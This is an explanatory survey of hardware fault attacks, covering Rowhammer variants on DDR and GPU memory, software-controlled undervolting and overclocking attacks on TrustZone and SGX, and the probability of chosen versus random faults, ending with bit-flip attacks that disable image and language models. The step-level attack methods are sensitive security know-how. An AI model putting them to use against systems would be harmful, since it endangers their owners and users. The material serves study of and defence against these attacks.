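3. The attacker changes one bit of the word at a time and hammers again. When the slow reads stop, the last bit changed is the weak one.
4. After finding three weak cells in the same word, the attacker sets all three to values they can flip from and hammers once more.

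The hardware then "corrects" a fourth bit and returns the wrong data without warning. A later attack, ECC.fail, did the same to DDR4. Each DDR5 chip has an additional error-correcting code inside it, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that the ETH Zurich team that attacked these chips in 2025 said it had proved that this code "does not stop RowHammer".

### Target row refresh

DDR4 memory chips added a built-in defence called target row refresh (TRR). A circuit samples the activations in each bank, identifies the most frequently activated rows, and refreshes the neighbouring rows before those neighbours lose too much charge. Keeping a counter for each of tens of thousands of rows would take a lot of space, so the circuit typically tracks only about 16 rows per bank, which is enough if an attacker hammers one or two.

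TRRespass, published in 2020, hammered many rows at once. Most were decoys far from the victim, used only to fill up the tracker, which then often missed the rows next to the victim. According to Hu and colleagues, this brought bit flips back on roughly 30% of DDR4 modules.

TRRespass activated every row equally often, so it spent most of its time on decoys. Blacksmith (2021) activated the rows beside the victim more often than the decoys, and varied when it did so. It worked on a wider range of modules and flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte. Such patterns succeed repeatedly because TRR acts during ordinary refreshes, which come at regular intervals. The SMASH attack synchronised its pattern with these refreshes, and *GPUHammer* explains that the defence then fails the same way each time.

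Half-Double undermined a different assumption, that hammering a row endangers only the rows right next to it. It flips bits two rows away from the row that the attacker hammers hardest. TRR can contribute to this, because each refresh of the row in between also disturbs the row beyond it.

### DDR5

In the first results for DDR5, ETH Zurich's ZenHammer attack flipped bits on only one of ten devices. The researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, concluded that attacking the other nine would require better hammering patterns, and did not claim that those devices were safe.

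In *Phoenix*, first released in September 2025, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how TRR behaves in DDR5. It has far fewer blind spots than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals. An attacker therefore has to stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes, and losing synchronization even once ruins the pattern. Their attack, also called Phoenix, corrects its timing when this happens. It flipped bits on all 15 modules tested, and in one demonstration an ordinary program gained root access in 109 seconds on a desktop PC with default settings. Kaspersky's article *Phoenix* adds that the researchers proposed using the attack to steal a private key from memory. All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, so the result does not show whether other manufacturers' DDR5 is vulnerable to the attack.

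The DDR5 standard includes another protection, called refresh management, in which the memory controller gives a busy bank extra time for refreshes. After ZenHammer, AMD's recommended protections included using processors that support this feature, such as the Ryzen 7000 series. But Hu and colleagues cite research showing that the memory controllers of DDR5 processors don't use it, and Phoenix succeeded on a processor in that series, the Ryzen 7 7700X.

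AMD has since changed how its processors refresh memory. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, reports that new BIOS versions for some Ryzen motherboards turn on a "Mixed Refresh Mode" by default. The mode may slow memory, but PC Games Hardware, the German magazine that described the change, gave no measurements of its own. The Phoenix researchers found that tripling the refresh rate slowed their machine by 8.4%, but that figure doesn't apply here because AMD uses a different method. Manually tuned memory may become unstable in the new mode. Owners can switch back to the old mode, but they then lose the protection.

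### A counter for every row

Per-row activation counting (PRAC), a newer addition to the DDR5 standard, removes the weakness that TRRespass and Blacksmith exploited. It gives every row its own counter, stored in extra cells in that row, so decoy rows can't push a frequently activated row out of a small tracker.

*Loaded Dice* (2026) describes the procedure. Each time the chip closes a row, it reads the row's counter, adds one and writes it back. When a counter reaches a set threshold, the chip sends an alert to the memory controller. The controller may carry on for up to 180 nanoseconds, then must issue one, two or four commands that each stop all traffic on that memory channel for 350 nanoseconds. The chip uses this time to refresh the threatened rows.

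Updating the counters slows every activation, even when no one is attacking. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) puts the average slowdown at 8.4%, and *CnC-PRAC* (2025) puts it at up to 10%. Storing the counters in a separate part of the chip avoids most of the delay but can raise energy use by more than 10%.

As of August 2026, PRAC was still optional in DDR5, so manufacturers could sell standard-compliant memory without it. *From Fleet to Lab* expects today's modules to remain in use for perhaps another decade. It proposes putting the defence in the memory controller instead, which would also protect modules that lack counters. One version adds no overhead in normal use and 4.3% under attack.

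Most known objections to PRAC concern speed. An attacker can hammer rows just to trigger alerts. If each alert requires four commands, it stops the channel for 1,400 nanoseconds, long enough for about 25 activations, and every program using the channel has to wait. *PRACtical* (2025) proposes stopping only the banks under attack, which kept the slowdown below 6% in a simulated attack of this kind.

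*Loaded Dice* cites two PRAC designs that would protect even chips whose bits flip after fewer than 100 activations, whereas current chips need thousands. But these are research designs, and the safety of a commercial chip depends on the threshold its manufacturer chooses. PRAC also counts only how often a row opens, so designers have to allow for RowPress, a related effect that researchers described in 2023, which flips bits by keeping a row open for longer.

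### Graphics memory

Until 2025, nobody had reported Rowhammer on graphics cards. Their GDDR6 memory has its own form of TRR. A GPU also takes about 300 nanoseconds to fetch data from this memory, five times as long as a typical processor takes with ordinary memory, so a single thread (one sequence of instructions) is too slow to hammer effectively while also activating enough decoys.

In a typical GPUHammer pattern, 24 threads running at once each activated a different row, one beside the victim and 23 decoys. That was enough to overflow a 16-row tracker. In about 30 hours, GPUHammer found eight flips in four banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card. As Lin and colleagues recount in *GPUBreach*, flips significantly reduced the accuracy of neural networks stored there by changing their weights, the numbers that determine a network's output.

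The earlier eight flips were all on one card. Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000 cards and found flips on 16. They had discovered that the card's TRR mostly sampled the first 18 or so of about 27 activations in each refresh interval, so they hammered the rows on both sides of the victim near the end of the interval. In four banks of one card, their method produced 379 flips, while GPUHammer's code produced 11. They found no flips on eight cards of the next generation, which use a different type of memory, GDDR6X, and they could not explain why.

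### From the graphics card to the whole computer

GDDRHammer was one of three attacks in April 2026 that turned such flips into control of the host computer. The others were GPUBreach and Wan, Guo and colleagues' *GeForge*. GeForge caused over 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, according to Wan and colleagues' slides. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) gives the exact count as 1,171, with another 202 on the A6000.

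All three attacks corrupt the GPU's page tables, much as Project Zero's attack corrupted Linux's. A GPU stores these tables in its own memory, and an attacker who controls them can read and change everything else in that memory, including other users' data.

Getting a page table into a vulnerable row takes several steps. While developing GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver puts page tables in a reserved region far from user data until that region is full, then takes more space from the memory that programs also use. Filling the region in the obvious way would have needed about 256 GB, far more than the card has, but they did it with 1 GB by making the driver use smaller pages. They then freed a block containing a weak cell just before the driver needed space for a new page table.

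GDDRHammer and GeForge change the field in a page table entry that records whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the computer's main memory. The GPU can then read and write main memory without going through the operating system.

An IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) can block this. This hardware limits each device to the regions of main memory that the operating system has assigned to it. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only when the IOMMU is off, as it commonly is on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux.

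GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on because the GPU writes only to memory it is allowed to use, and NVIDIA's driver makes the harmful writes. The driver runs in the kernel, shares some data structures with the GPU, and trusts their contents. After taking over the GPU, the attacker writes false values into those structures. Bugs in the driver then cause it to write outside its own buffers into other kernel memory, which lets the attacker become root.

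### Error correction on the graphics card

The obvious remedy for these attacks was ECC. In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA pointed out in a notice that the researchers' work showed that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The attacks flipped so few bits that two flips in the same word were very unlikely. But ECC can slow a GPU by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory, and the GPUBreach researchers found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

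GPUThor then raised the number of flips. It found that GPUs merge repeated requests for the same row if they come from the same group of 32 threads, so earlier attempts to hammer one row harder had produced few extra activations. GPUThor spreads the requests over different groups. It also found that TRR on these cards acted only about once in 72 refresh intervals. Its six-interval pattern hammers the row beside the victim heavily for five intervals, then accesses only decoys in the sixth.

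| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Controls the host computer | Works with the IOMMU on | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | no | – | no |
| GeForge | 18 | yes | no | no |
| GPUBreach | 45 | yes | yes | no |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | yes | no | no |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | yes | with a triple flip | yes |

The researchers hammered four banks of an A6000 with ECC switched on. They caused 94 double flips, which ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip, which ECC miscorrected without a warning. The triple flip was enough to take over the computer even with the IOMMU on.

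Attackers can also use double flips. When the GPU detects one, the driver stops every program on the card, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, and the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted page table until then. If the IOMMU is off, the program can gain root access in less than one millisecond. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were in positions suitable for this attack. The designers of the ECC had to decide how quickly a program should stop after an error, and a 10-millisecond delay would hardly matter if the error were accidental.

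An attacker can also keep crashing the card instead of trying to take control. Each double flip requires a reset. At about one double flip an hour and 18 minutes per repair, a cloud machine would be out of service for around five and a half hours a day. A dishonest owner might also hammer a card until it qualified for a free replacement. Reaching that point took 18 hours in the researchers' test.

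### How NVIDIA and Google responded

The GPUBreach team reported its attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice. Google paid a bounty of $600. Google researchers also co-wrote the Phoenix paper, and Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the test equipment used to study DDR5's defences.

NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August 2026, a few days before GPUThor became public. According to OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer as a complete defence. It also advises owners to turn on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares a GPU. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host computer. This is true of the attack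 that uses double flips, but not of the one that uses a triple flip.

### Is Rowhammer mostly a laboratory attack?

Antipov reported in October 2026 that there were no confirmed cases of Rowhammer in real incidents, and the record supports this. The article's headline goes too far in calling the attack hypothetical, since Phoenix took over an ordinary PC in under two minutes.

Someone who can run Rowhammer already has a program on the victim's machine, and from there a software bug is often an easier way to gain more privileges. The bug also works the same way on every machine with the same software, while Rowhammer depends on the particular memory chips. Preparing the GPUThor attack with ECC on took four days on a card in the researchers' own laboratory, which would not be worth the effort for most criminals.

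The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful attack may leave little trace. Memory without ECC keeps no record of flipped bits. With ECC, the memory controller raises an alarm for an uncorrectable error or for repeated corrected ones, according to *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026). But failing memory, which is common, triggers the same alarms. On the GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested, the count of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand, and a triple flip did not show up as an uncorrectable error.

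The attacks are also getting faster. With GPUHammer's method, taking over an A6000 without ECC took almost 22 hours, most of it spent looking for a useful flip. GPUThor's method cut this to 1.1 minutes. The exploit code was due to become public on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

For the owner of a single home computer, Rowhammer probably matters less than ordinary software updates. It matters more to a company that rents out shared GPUs, because strangers routinely run their own programs on its hardware. GPUThor produced no flips on the newer cards tested, or on those with HBM, the memory in many data-centre GPUs. Nine of ten DDR5 devices had also passed their first test.

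## Can software cause voltage and clock faults from inside the machine?

An attacker glitches a smartcard or a game console by connecting equipment to the chip. But modern processors have built-in controls for voltage and clock speed, which software uses to save energy. Since 2017, researchers have used these controls to cause faults from software alone. The attacks need administrator rights, but they expose secrets that even an administrator is not supposed to see.

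### Why software sets the voltage and the clock

A processor's power consumption is roughly proportional to f × V², where f is the clock frequency and V is the supply voltage. Halving the frequency alone halves the power but doubles the time each task takes, so it saves no energy. A slower clock also allows a lower voltage, which does save energy. At half the frequency and 80% of the voltage, a chip draws 32% of the power and uses 64% of the energy for the same task.

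Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) adjusts both settings to the workload. Part of it has to run in software, because the operating system has the best information about how busy the machine is. The manufacturer supplies a list of frequencies with a suitable voltage for each. *CLKscrew* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) reports 15 such pairs for the Nexus 6 phone. But the phone's kernel sets frequency and voltage through separate controls, so it can also combine a high frequency with a voltage too low for it.

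As with an external glitch, the circuit then misses its timing, and some flip-flops store the wrong bits. They work correctly only if

clock period ≥ flip-flop time + slowest path + setup time

After a clock tick, the first flip-flop takes a moment to store its value. The signal then travels through the transistors to the next flip-flop, where it must be steady for a short time before the next tick.

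Suppose the slowest path takes 0.30 nanoseconds and the other two terms add 0.05, for a total of 0.35. At 2.65 GHz, the Nexus 6's top advertised speed, the clock period is 0.377 nanoseconds, so the signal arrives in time. At 3.69 GHz the period is only 0.271 nanoseconds, and the second flip-flop stores an old value. Lowering the voltage can have the same effect at 2.65 GHz. If it slows the path to 0.35 nanoseconds, the total rises to 0.40, which is longer than the 0.377-nanosecond period.

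### CLKSCREW and the phone's secure world

ARM's TrustZone divides a phone into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a trusted world for sensitive jobs such as storing keys and enforcing copy protection on films. The hardware prevents the normal world, including Android's kernel, from reading the trusted world's memory. But both worlds run on the same processor cores, so a change to a core's clock or voltage affects whichever world is running on it.

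Tang and colleagues attacked a Nexus 6 with a malicious kernel driver. They found that the hardware did not restrict frequency or voltage to safe values. Each of the phone's four cores has its own clock, so the driver could run on one core at a safe speed while it overclocked another that was executing trusted code. The driver monitored the processor's cache for signs that the trusted code had reached a certain point, waited briefly, and then raised that core's clock frequency for a very short time.

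In their first experiment, they recovered a key for AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. They needed about 20 attempts to corrupt one byte at the right stage of a decryption. Comparing the correct and faulty results took about 12 minutes and left 3,650 possible keys, few enough to try them all. They attacked a textbook AES program that they had installed in TrustZone themselves by exploiting an old software bug.

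Their second experiment is more convincing because it defeated the phone's own protection. Before loading code into TrustZone, the phone checks an RSA signature on it. During this check, it reverses the byte order of N, the public number in the RSA key. The reversal takes about 65,000 of the check's roughly 1.08 billion clock cycles. The researchers caused a fault during the reversal that changed two bytes of N and made it easy to factor. They could then calculate a matching private key and sign their own code with it, as in the Flip Feng Shui attack. They got the fault they needed about once in 65 attempts.

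The chip and phone makers reproduced the fault within three weeks and began work on repairs. In June 2019, a public vulnerability entry for a long list of Qualcomm chips described the same kind of attack without naming CLKSCREW. According to NIST's *CVE-2017-8252 Detail*, the kernel "can inject faults in computations during the execution of TrustZone". INCIBE's *CVE-2017-8252* (2019) classifies the weakness as improper authorisation, a security category rather than a reliability one. ARM has recommended that manufacturers restrict these controls, but Le Gonidec, Méndez Real and colleagues (2024), in *Do Not Trust Power Management*, knew of no official manufacturer's documentation confirming that any had done so.

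### Wrong answers inside Intel's enclaves

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect programs, called enclaves, from all other software on the computer. The processor encrypts an enclave's memory and checks it for changes, so a Rowhammer bit flip there only halts the machine. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues avoided this check by causing errors inside the processor, before the results reached memory, so SGX protected the wrong results as if they were correct.

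Plundervolt uses an undocumented register that lets privileged software raise or lower the processor's voltage in steps of about a millivolt. Others had already worked out how the register functions by studying PC tuning tools. The attacker, who needs root access, lowers the voltage just before the enclave runs and restores it afterwards. The drop must be large enough to cause errors but too small to freeze the computer. On one processor, a particular multiplication went wrong after about 10 million repetitions at 132 millivolts below normal and after about a million at 141, and the computer crashed at 161.

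Plundervolt worked on every SGX processor tested, from Intel's Skylake generation of 2015 onwards. To steal an RSA key, the researchers first lowered the voltage for the whole signing operation. This probably corrupted both halves of the RSA-CRT calculation, but the attack needs one half to be correct. When they instead restored the voltage a third of the way through, a single faulty result gave them a 2,048-bit key. Recovering an AES key took a couple of minutes.

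They also attacked code that had nothing to do with encryption. They wrote an enclave that kept a list of approved software authors and found each entry by multiplying its position by the size of an entry. A faulty multiplication produced an address outside the enclave's protected memory, where the attacker had placed a false entry. The list needed about 530,000 entries for this to work reliably, so it was an artificial target. But ordinary programs often multiply too, so protecting only the encryption code would not be enough.

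Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues (2019), in *V0LTpwn*, independently attacked SGX through the same register, also with root access. Intel processors have circuits that detect and sometimes correct hardware errors. As the researchers lowered the voltage on two desktop processors, an i7-7700K and an i7-8700K, the circuits at first corrected the errors. At much lower voltages, the system became unstable. In a narrow range between the two, about 5 millivolts above the point of instability, results were wrong and the circuits did not detect the errors.

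In that range, they could make a simple enclave follow the wrong branch in up to 99% of runs. They also corrupted a calculation that checks whether a message is authentic in Intel's encryption library for enclaves, but they did not recover a key. About 96% of attempts succeeded on the most vulnerable core of the i7-8700K, compared with 18–20% on the i7-7700K.

Qiu and colleagues developed the third attack, VoltJockey. They first used it against TrustZone, which CLKSCREW had also attacked, but they changed the voltage instead of the clock. They then extended it to SGX. Intel handled Plundervolt and V0LTpwn as one vulnerability, which Murdock and colleagues had reported in June 2019.

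### Why it matters if the attacker is already an administrator

On an ordinary computer, an attack that requires root access usually gains nothing, since root can already read every program's memory. Murdock and colleagues found that software could lower the voltage on Intel processors made long before SGX, but they did not consider this a security threat because there was no plausible target. The same control became a vulnerability once Intel promised that SGX enclaves would be safe from users with root access.

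People use enclaves because they don't trust whoever controls the machine. A hospital might process patient records on a rented server without wanting the cloud company's staff to read them. A film company might want to keep its decryption keys from customers who fully control their own devices. Even if the administrator is honest, an intruder may take over the operating system. Le Gonidec and colleagues cite the size of the Linux kernel, more than 27 million lines of code in 2020, as a reason not to trust it with critical secrets.

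The attacks therefore start from kernel access, which is often the end point of a Rowhammer attack by an ordinary program. From there, an attacker can use voltage faults to get into an enclave.

### Why the controls had escaped security review

Tang and colleagues attribute the oversight to how companies develop power management. Hardware and software teams have to cooperate closely on it while under pressure to cut costs and release products quickly. Because no attacks were known, the teams concentrated on making the controls save energy and work correctly. Tang and colleagues describe their work as the first security review of DVFS.

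There were also practical reasons to leave out hardware limits. The safe range becomes clear only after finished chips are tested, and it varies even between chips from the same wafer. Phone makers also use the same power-management chip with different processors. The Nexus 6 and Samsung's Galaxy Note 4 share one, so a limit that suited one phone might not suit the other.

Intel had not published how the voltage register on PCs worked, and Murdock and colleagues say that such features were therefore "scarcely studied from a security perspective". Kenjar and colleagues say that PCs also seemed safer than phones because they usually managed power less aggressively, gave software less direct control over it, and had circuits to detect hardware errors.

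Before Intel's older security technology, TXT, starts a trusted program, the processor checks that its voltage and clock settings are known to be good. So someone at Intel had considered bad settings when designing trusted software, at least as a source of malfunction. The same check would not have been enough for SGX, because TXT hands control to the trusted program, whereas untrusted software keeps running alongside an SGX enclave and can lower the voltage after the check.

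### Locking the register

In December 2019, Intel released updates that locked the voltage to its default settings, as The Hacker News (2019) reported. According to Murdock and colleagues, a BIOS update disables the register, and an update to the processor's internal code adds the register's status to SGX's attestation, the procedure by which a remote customer checks the machine before trusting it. The second update is needed because the attacker may control the BIOS. It lets the customer refuse to send secrets to a computer on which the register still works.

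The BIOS updates depended on each computer's manufacturer. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) found that two of its three test machines still allowed undervolting with the latest BIOS. Dell, however, removed the feature and gave owners no way to turn it back on, so those who had used it to reduce heat and power consumption lost that benefit. Le Gonidec and colleagues object that such restrictions waste power and leave the underlying weakness in place.

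The alternatives have problems too. The processor could permit only safe voltages, but someone would have to test every chip at every frequency, and the safe values may change as the chip ages. It could return to normal voltage whenever an enclave starts, but Murdock and colleagues measured a delay of at least 500,000 clock ticks before a voltage change took effect. Running each enclave twice and comparing the results would catch most errors but slow execution considerably.

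### A $30 circuit board

The lock closes the route through software, but the processor still has to send voltage settings to a separate chip on the motherboard, the voltage regulator. They travel over a three-wire connection with no authentication. Chen and colleagues built a device for about $30 that sends its own commands over two of these wires. With it, they recovered an RSA key from an enclave on a machine with the register disabled. On another machine, they stole the AES key from a sample file-encryption enclave that Microsoft supplies to developers. Causing the right fault took less than 15 seconds, and computing the key took about two minutes.

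The device also controls timing better than the register does, and it revealed a new type of fault. If the voltage drops at the right moment, the processor writes a value to memory slightly late, and the next instruction reads the old one. A program may then check an outdated value against a limit and write past the end of an array.

When the researchers reported this in March 2020, Intel declined to address it, replying that opening the case to tamper with the hardware was "out of scope for SGX threat model". Chen and colleagues point out that many researchers and companies had assumed otherwise. Microsoft, for example, advertised its SGX cloud service as a protection against insiders, who at a cloud company include people who can open the servers. Intel is entitled to define what its product protects against, but a customer who relied on Microsoft's advertising would have expected protection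 from this kind of tampering.

Authenticating the signals on the wires would not solve the problem, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Chen and colleagues suggest that future processors could monitor their own voltage, as smartcards do. They also note that AMD's processors communicate with a regulator over a similar connection, so the same attack might work on them, though they did not test it.

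### Which part of the physical-access assumption fell

In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) found another way to reach the voltage regulator from software. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff manage the machine remotely. On a widely used Supermicro motherboard, this controller is connected to the regulator, and flaws in the controller's software let an attacker send commands to the regulator. Someone with root access to the server could cause faults without adding any hardware, or raise the voltage enough to destroy the processor. Supermicro published a security advisory. Intel said its own server boards were not vulnerable and did not comment on the effect on SGX.

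An intruder with kernel access can disturb a machine's voltage or clock from anywhere if the machine lets software control them. On such machines, the assumption that an attacker must touch the machine, or at least be near it, no longer holds. Kenjar and colleagues note that the intruder can make most of the preparations on another processor of the same model, but must make the final adjustments on the target because each core behaves a little differently.

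These attacks still require administrator rights, unlike Rowhammer. If the manufacturer has locked the register and software cannot reach the regulator another way, an attacker again needs physical access. Cloud customers who check for the lock through attestation are therefore protected against an intruder who uses the register, but a technician with physical access could still attack them using a $30 circuit board.

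Changes in power management may make any remaining software route more useful to attackers. Le Gonidec and colleagues report that a voltage change took about a millisecond on the first systems attacked in this way, but some experimental regulators now need less than a microsecond. More processors also give each core its own voltage. Both changes save energy, but faster voltage changes would also let an attacker aim a fault at fewer instructions, and separate voltages would let the attacker keep the attacking core stable.

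## Why does a fault's probability stop mattering once an attacker can choose it?

Nearly all the faults in these attacks are rare in ordinary use, and the engineers who treated them as a reliability problem often had good data showing that they were rare. But a failure rate measures how often faults occur by chance, whereas an attacker looks for one useful fault and causes it.

### From an average to a choice

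Suppose chance can produce many different faults. Fault 1 has probability w₁ and does harm h₁, fault 2 has probability w₂ and does harm h₂, and so on. A reliability engineer wants to know the expected harm:

w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + w₃ × h₃ + …

A disastrous fault adds almost nothing to this sum if it is improbable enough. But an attacker who can cause any of the faults ignores the probabilities and picks the one with the largest h.

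For example, a computer with 8 GB of memory has about 69 billion bits. Suppose one of them controls whether every user may change the list of administrators. If two random bits flip each year, that bit will flip about once in 34 billion years. If the memory is ten times as reliable, it will flip about once in 340 billion years. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one flip in either case.

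Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*, gave this contrast its best-known names. "Murphy's computer" is a machine on which things go wrong by accident. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, says reliable software works on such a machine despite random errors and mistakes. "Satan's computer" is a network that an adversary controls, and its answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

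Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not tie the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-writing machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, then withdrew that person's money using his own PIN. Wear or a stray magnet would almost never turn one valid account number into another, so the bank could not have foreseen the attack from statistics on damaged cards.

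Random testing is also bad at finding such weaknesses. In 1978 Needham helped design an exchange of three short messages that lets two people prove their identities to each other. Nobody noticed for 17 years that a dishonest third person could impersonate one of the participants by passing messages between two such exchanges. The attack needs six messages in the right order, which random network errors would almost never produce.

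### What the attacker controls

Choosing when a fault occurs can matter as much as choosing where. In the CLKSCREW attack on a phone's signature check, a fault at a random moment would have hit the vulnerable step about once in 16,600 attempts. By timing the fault, the attackers got the exact error they needed about once in 65 attempts.

An attacker can also arrange the system so that more of the possible faults are useful. Govindavajhala and Appel's Java program could exploit about 70% of single-bit errors in its memory, compared with about 0.1% for errors in the code of an ordinary login program. It could even exploit some multi-bit errors. If six random bits flip in one 32-bit pointer, all six fall among the 26 usable positions about 25% of the time.

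Seaborn and Dullien's attack on Linux needed a bit flip to make a page table entry point to another page table. If the pages of the file they mapped had been adjacent in memory, a flip in a low bit of the page number would often have made the entry point to another page of the file, which is useless for the attack. They therefore fragmented the free memory first, so that the kernel allocated pages from scattered places.

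Failed attempts often do the attacker no harm. In the study that recovered RSA keys from web traffic, 189 of the 200 promising signatures revealed nothing, but testing each one took only a moment's computation. An attacker can discard such failures if success is easy to recognise, as it is when the calculation produces a factor of N.

An attacker has to find a repeatable fault only once. Seaborn and Dullien's program could record the addresses that had produced a useful flip and reuse them on a later run. A second attack on the same machine would therefore take less time than the average search for a flip.

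### Trying again

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the attack on the Xbox One, each try had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. At one try a second, 10,000 tries take two hours and 47 minutes and give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Another 10,000 tries raise that chance to 86%.

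| Chance of success per try | Time for a 50% chance, at one try a second | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 8 days | 35 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 22 years | 95 years |

The rate of tries matters as much as p. At 1,000 tries a second, an attacker would have a 95% chance of causing a one-in-a-billion fault within 35 days. If p is ten times smaller, the attack takes ten times as long, but an attacker with ten machines can make up the difference.

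### Two failures at once

Redundant systems rely on multiplying small probabilities. Suppose a machine has two control channels, either of which can run it safely, and each fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in any hour. If the failures are unrelated, both channels fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or about once in 1.1 million years.

The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

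The last term is 10⁻⁵ only if the second channel is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. If 1% of the first channel's failures have a cause that also disables the second, such as a fault in a shared power supply, the probability that both fail is about 10⁻⁷. That is once in about 1,100 years, a thousand times as often as if the failures were independent.

An attacker can be a common cause of this kind. If both channels use the same chip and the same software, a fault that works on one will probably work on the other, so the last term is close to 1. The first term is no longer 10⁻⁵, because the attacker causes that failure too. If the channels use different chips, the attacker has to find two faults, but this may only double the work, whereas it would take a million years for both channels to fail by chance.

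A similar mistake is to multiply the probability of a fault by the probability that a check misses it. An attacker can choose faults that the check will miss, as with the triple flips that get past ECC. For example, *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) simulates attacks on the weights of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with and without a defence called RADAR. RADAR stores a short checksum for each group of weights, in this case 512 eight-bit weights.

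Without RADAR, flipping one particular bit was enough to ruin the model's output. To get past RADAR, the attacker also flips a second bit in the same group, chosen so that the checksum stays the same. Llama-2-7B has about 52 billion of these weight bits, so a second random flip would have about one chance in 13 million of even landing in the right group. An attacker who knows how RADAR works can choose a suitable bit.

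### Chosen and random flips in neural networks

Neural networks allow an unusually clear comparison of chosen and random faults, because researchers can flip any bits they like in copies of the same network and measure the damage. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, did this with ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. Its weights, stored as 8-bit whole numbers, take up about 93.5 million bits. They chose the bits as follows:

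1. Run a sample of images through the network and calculate the gradient for each bit, an estimate of how much a change in that bit would increase the network's error.
2. In each layer of the network, flip the bit with the largest gradient, measure the error on the sample, and flip the bit back.
3. Find the layer where the error rose most and flip its bit for good. Then start again.

Flipping 13 chosen bits cut the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Flipping 100 random bits instead lowered it by less than one percentage point. The chance that 13 random flips would hit the same 13 bits is less than one in 10⁹³, though other sets of bits would also have worked. Two larger networks of the same type needed only 11 chosen flips each.

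The damage from a flip depends partly on the bit's position within the weight. In the usual 8-bit format, the top bit counts for −128 and the lowest for 1. If a weight is 5, flipping its lowest bit changes it to 4, but flipping its top bit changes it to −123. The weight's position in the network can matter too, since an error near the start may grow as it passes through the later layers. In another network, which sorted images into ten categories, 20 chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, while 20 in the last layer left it at about 85%.

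Random flips are far more dangerous if the weights are floating-point numbers, because some of their bits store the exponent, which sets the number's scale. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of a single random weight could ruin ResNet-18, because it made the weight enormous. A 32-bit weight has one such bit, so 100 random flips would hit at least one top exponent bit about 96% of the time. The gap in damage between chosen and random flips therefore depends on how the network stores its weights.

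Chosen sign-bit flips can do far more damage than random ones, even in floating-point networks. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, tested 48 image-recognition networks and found that many showed no consistent loss of accuracy after as many as 100,000 random sign flips. Two chosen flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, one of the networks tested, by 99.8%. The method for choosing them requires no images or test runs. It selects very large weights in the early layers, because flipping a weight's sign changes it by twice its size.

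Liu and Chen found the same contrast in much larger language models with 8-bit weights. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, and counted a model as ruined if its perplexity exceeded 100. Undamaged, Llama-2-7B scored about 5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B about 6. In each of 1,000 trials per model, they flipped more than 15 million random bits. This ruined Llama-2-7B in 0.1% of the trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.4%. When they chose the bits with the 2019 search method, 2 to 18 flips were enough to ruin each of the eight models they tested.

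The random trials also roughly indicate how rare fatal bits are. Each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping in a given trial. If a single fatal bit caused each ruined trial, Qwen2.5-7B would have about 115 such bits among about 52 billion. Llama-2-7B would have about three, though this estimate rests on only one ruined trial. The fatal bit that Liu and Chen located in Llama-2-7B belongs to a weight that the model multiplies by unusually large numbers, which greatly magnifies the error.

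An attacker can quickly find a bit that will disable a model if flipped. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) describes a search that took 12 minutes for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 18 minutes for one with 14 billion. With weights in a 16-bit floating-point format, flipping a single bit in each of the seven models attacked reduced its accuracy to 0% on a sample of multiple-choice questions. The changed weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for extreme values would not have found it.

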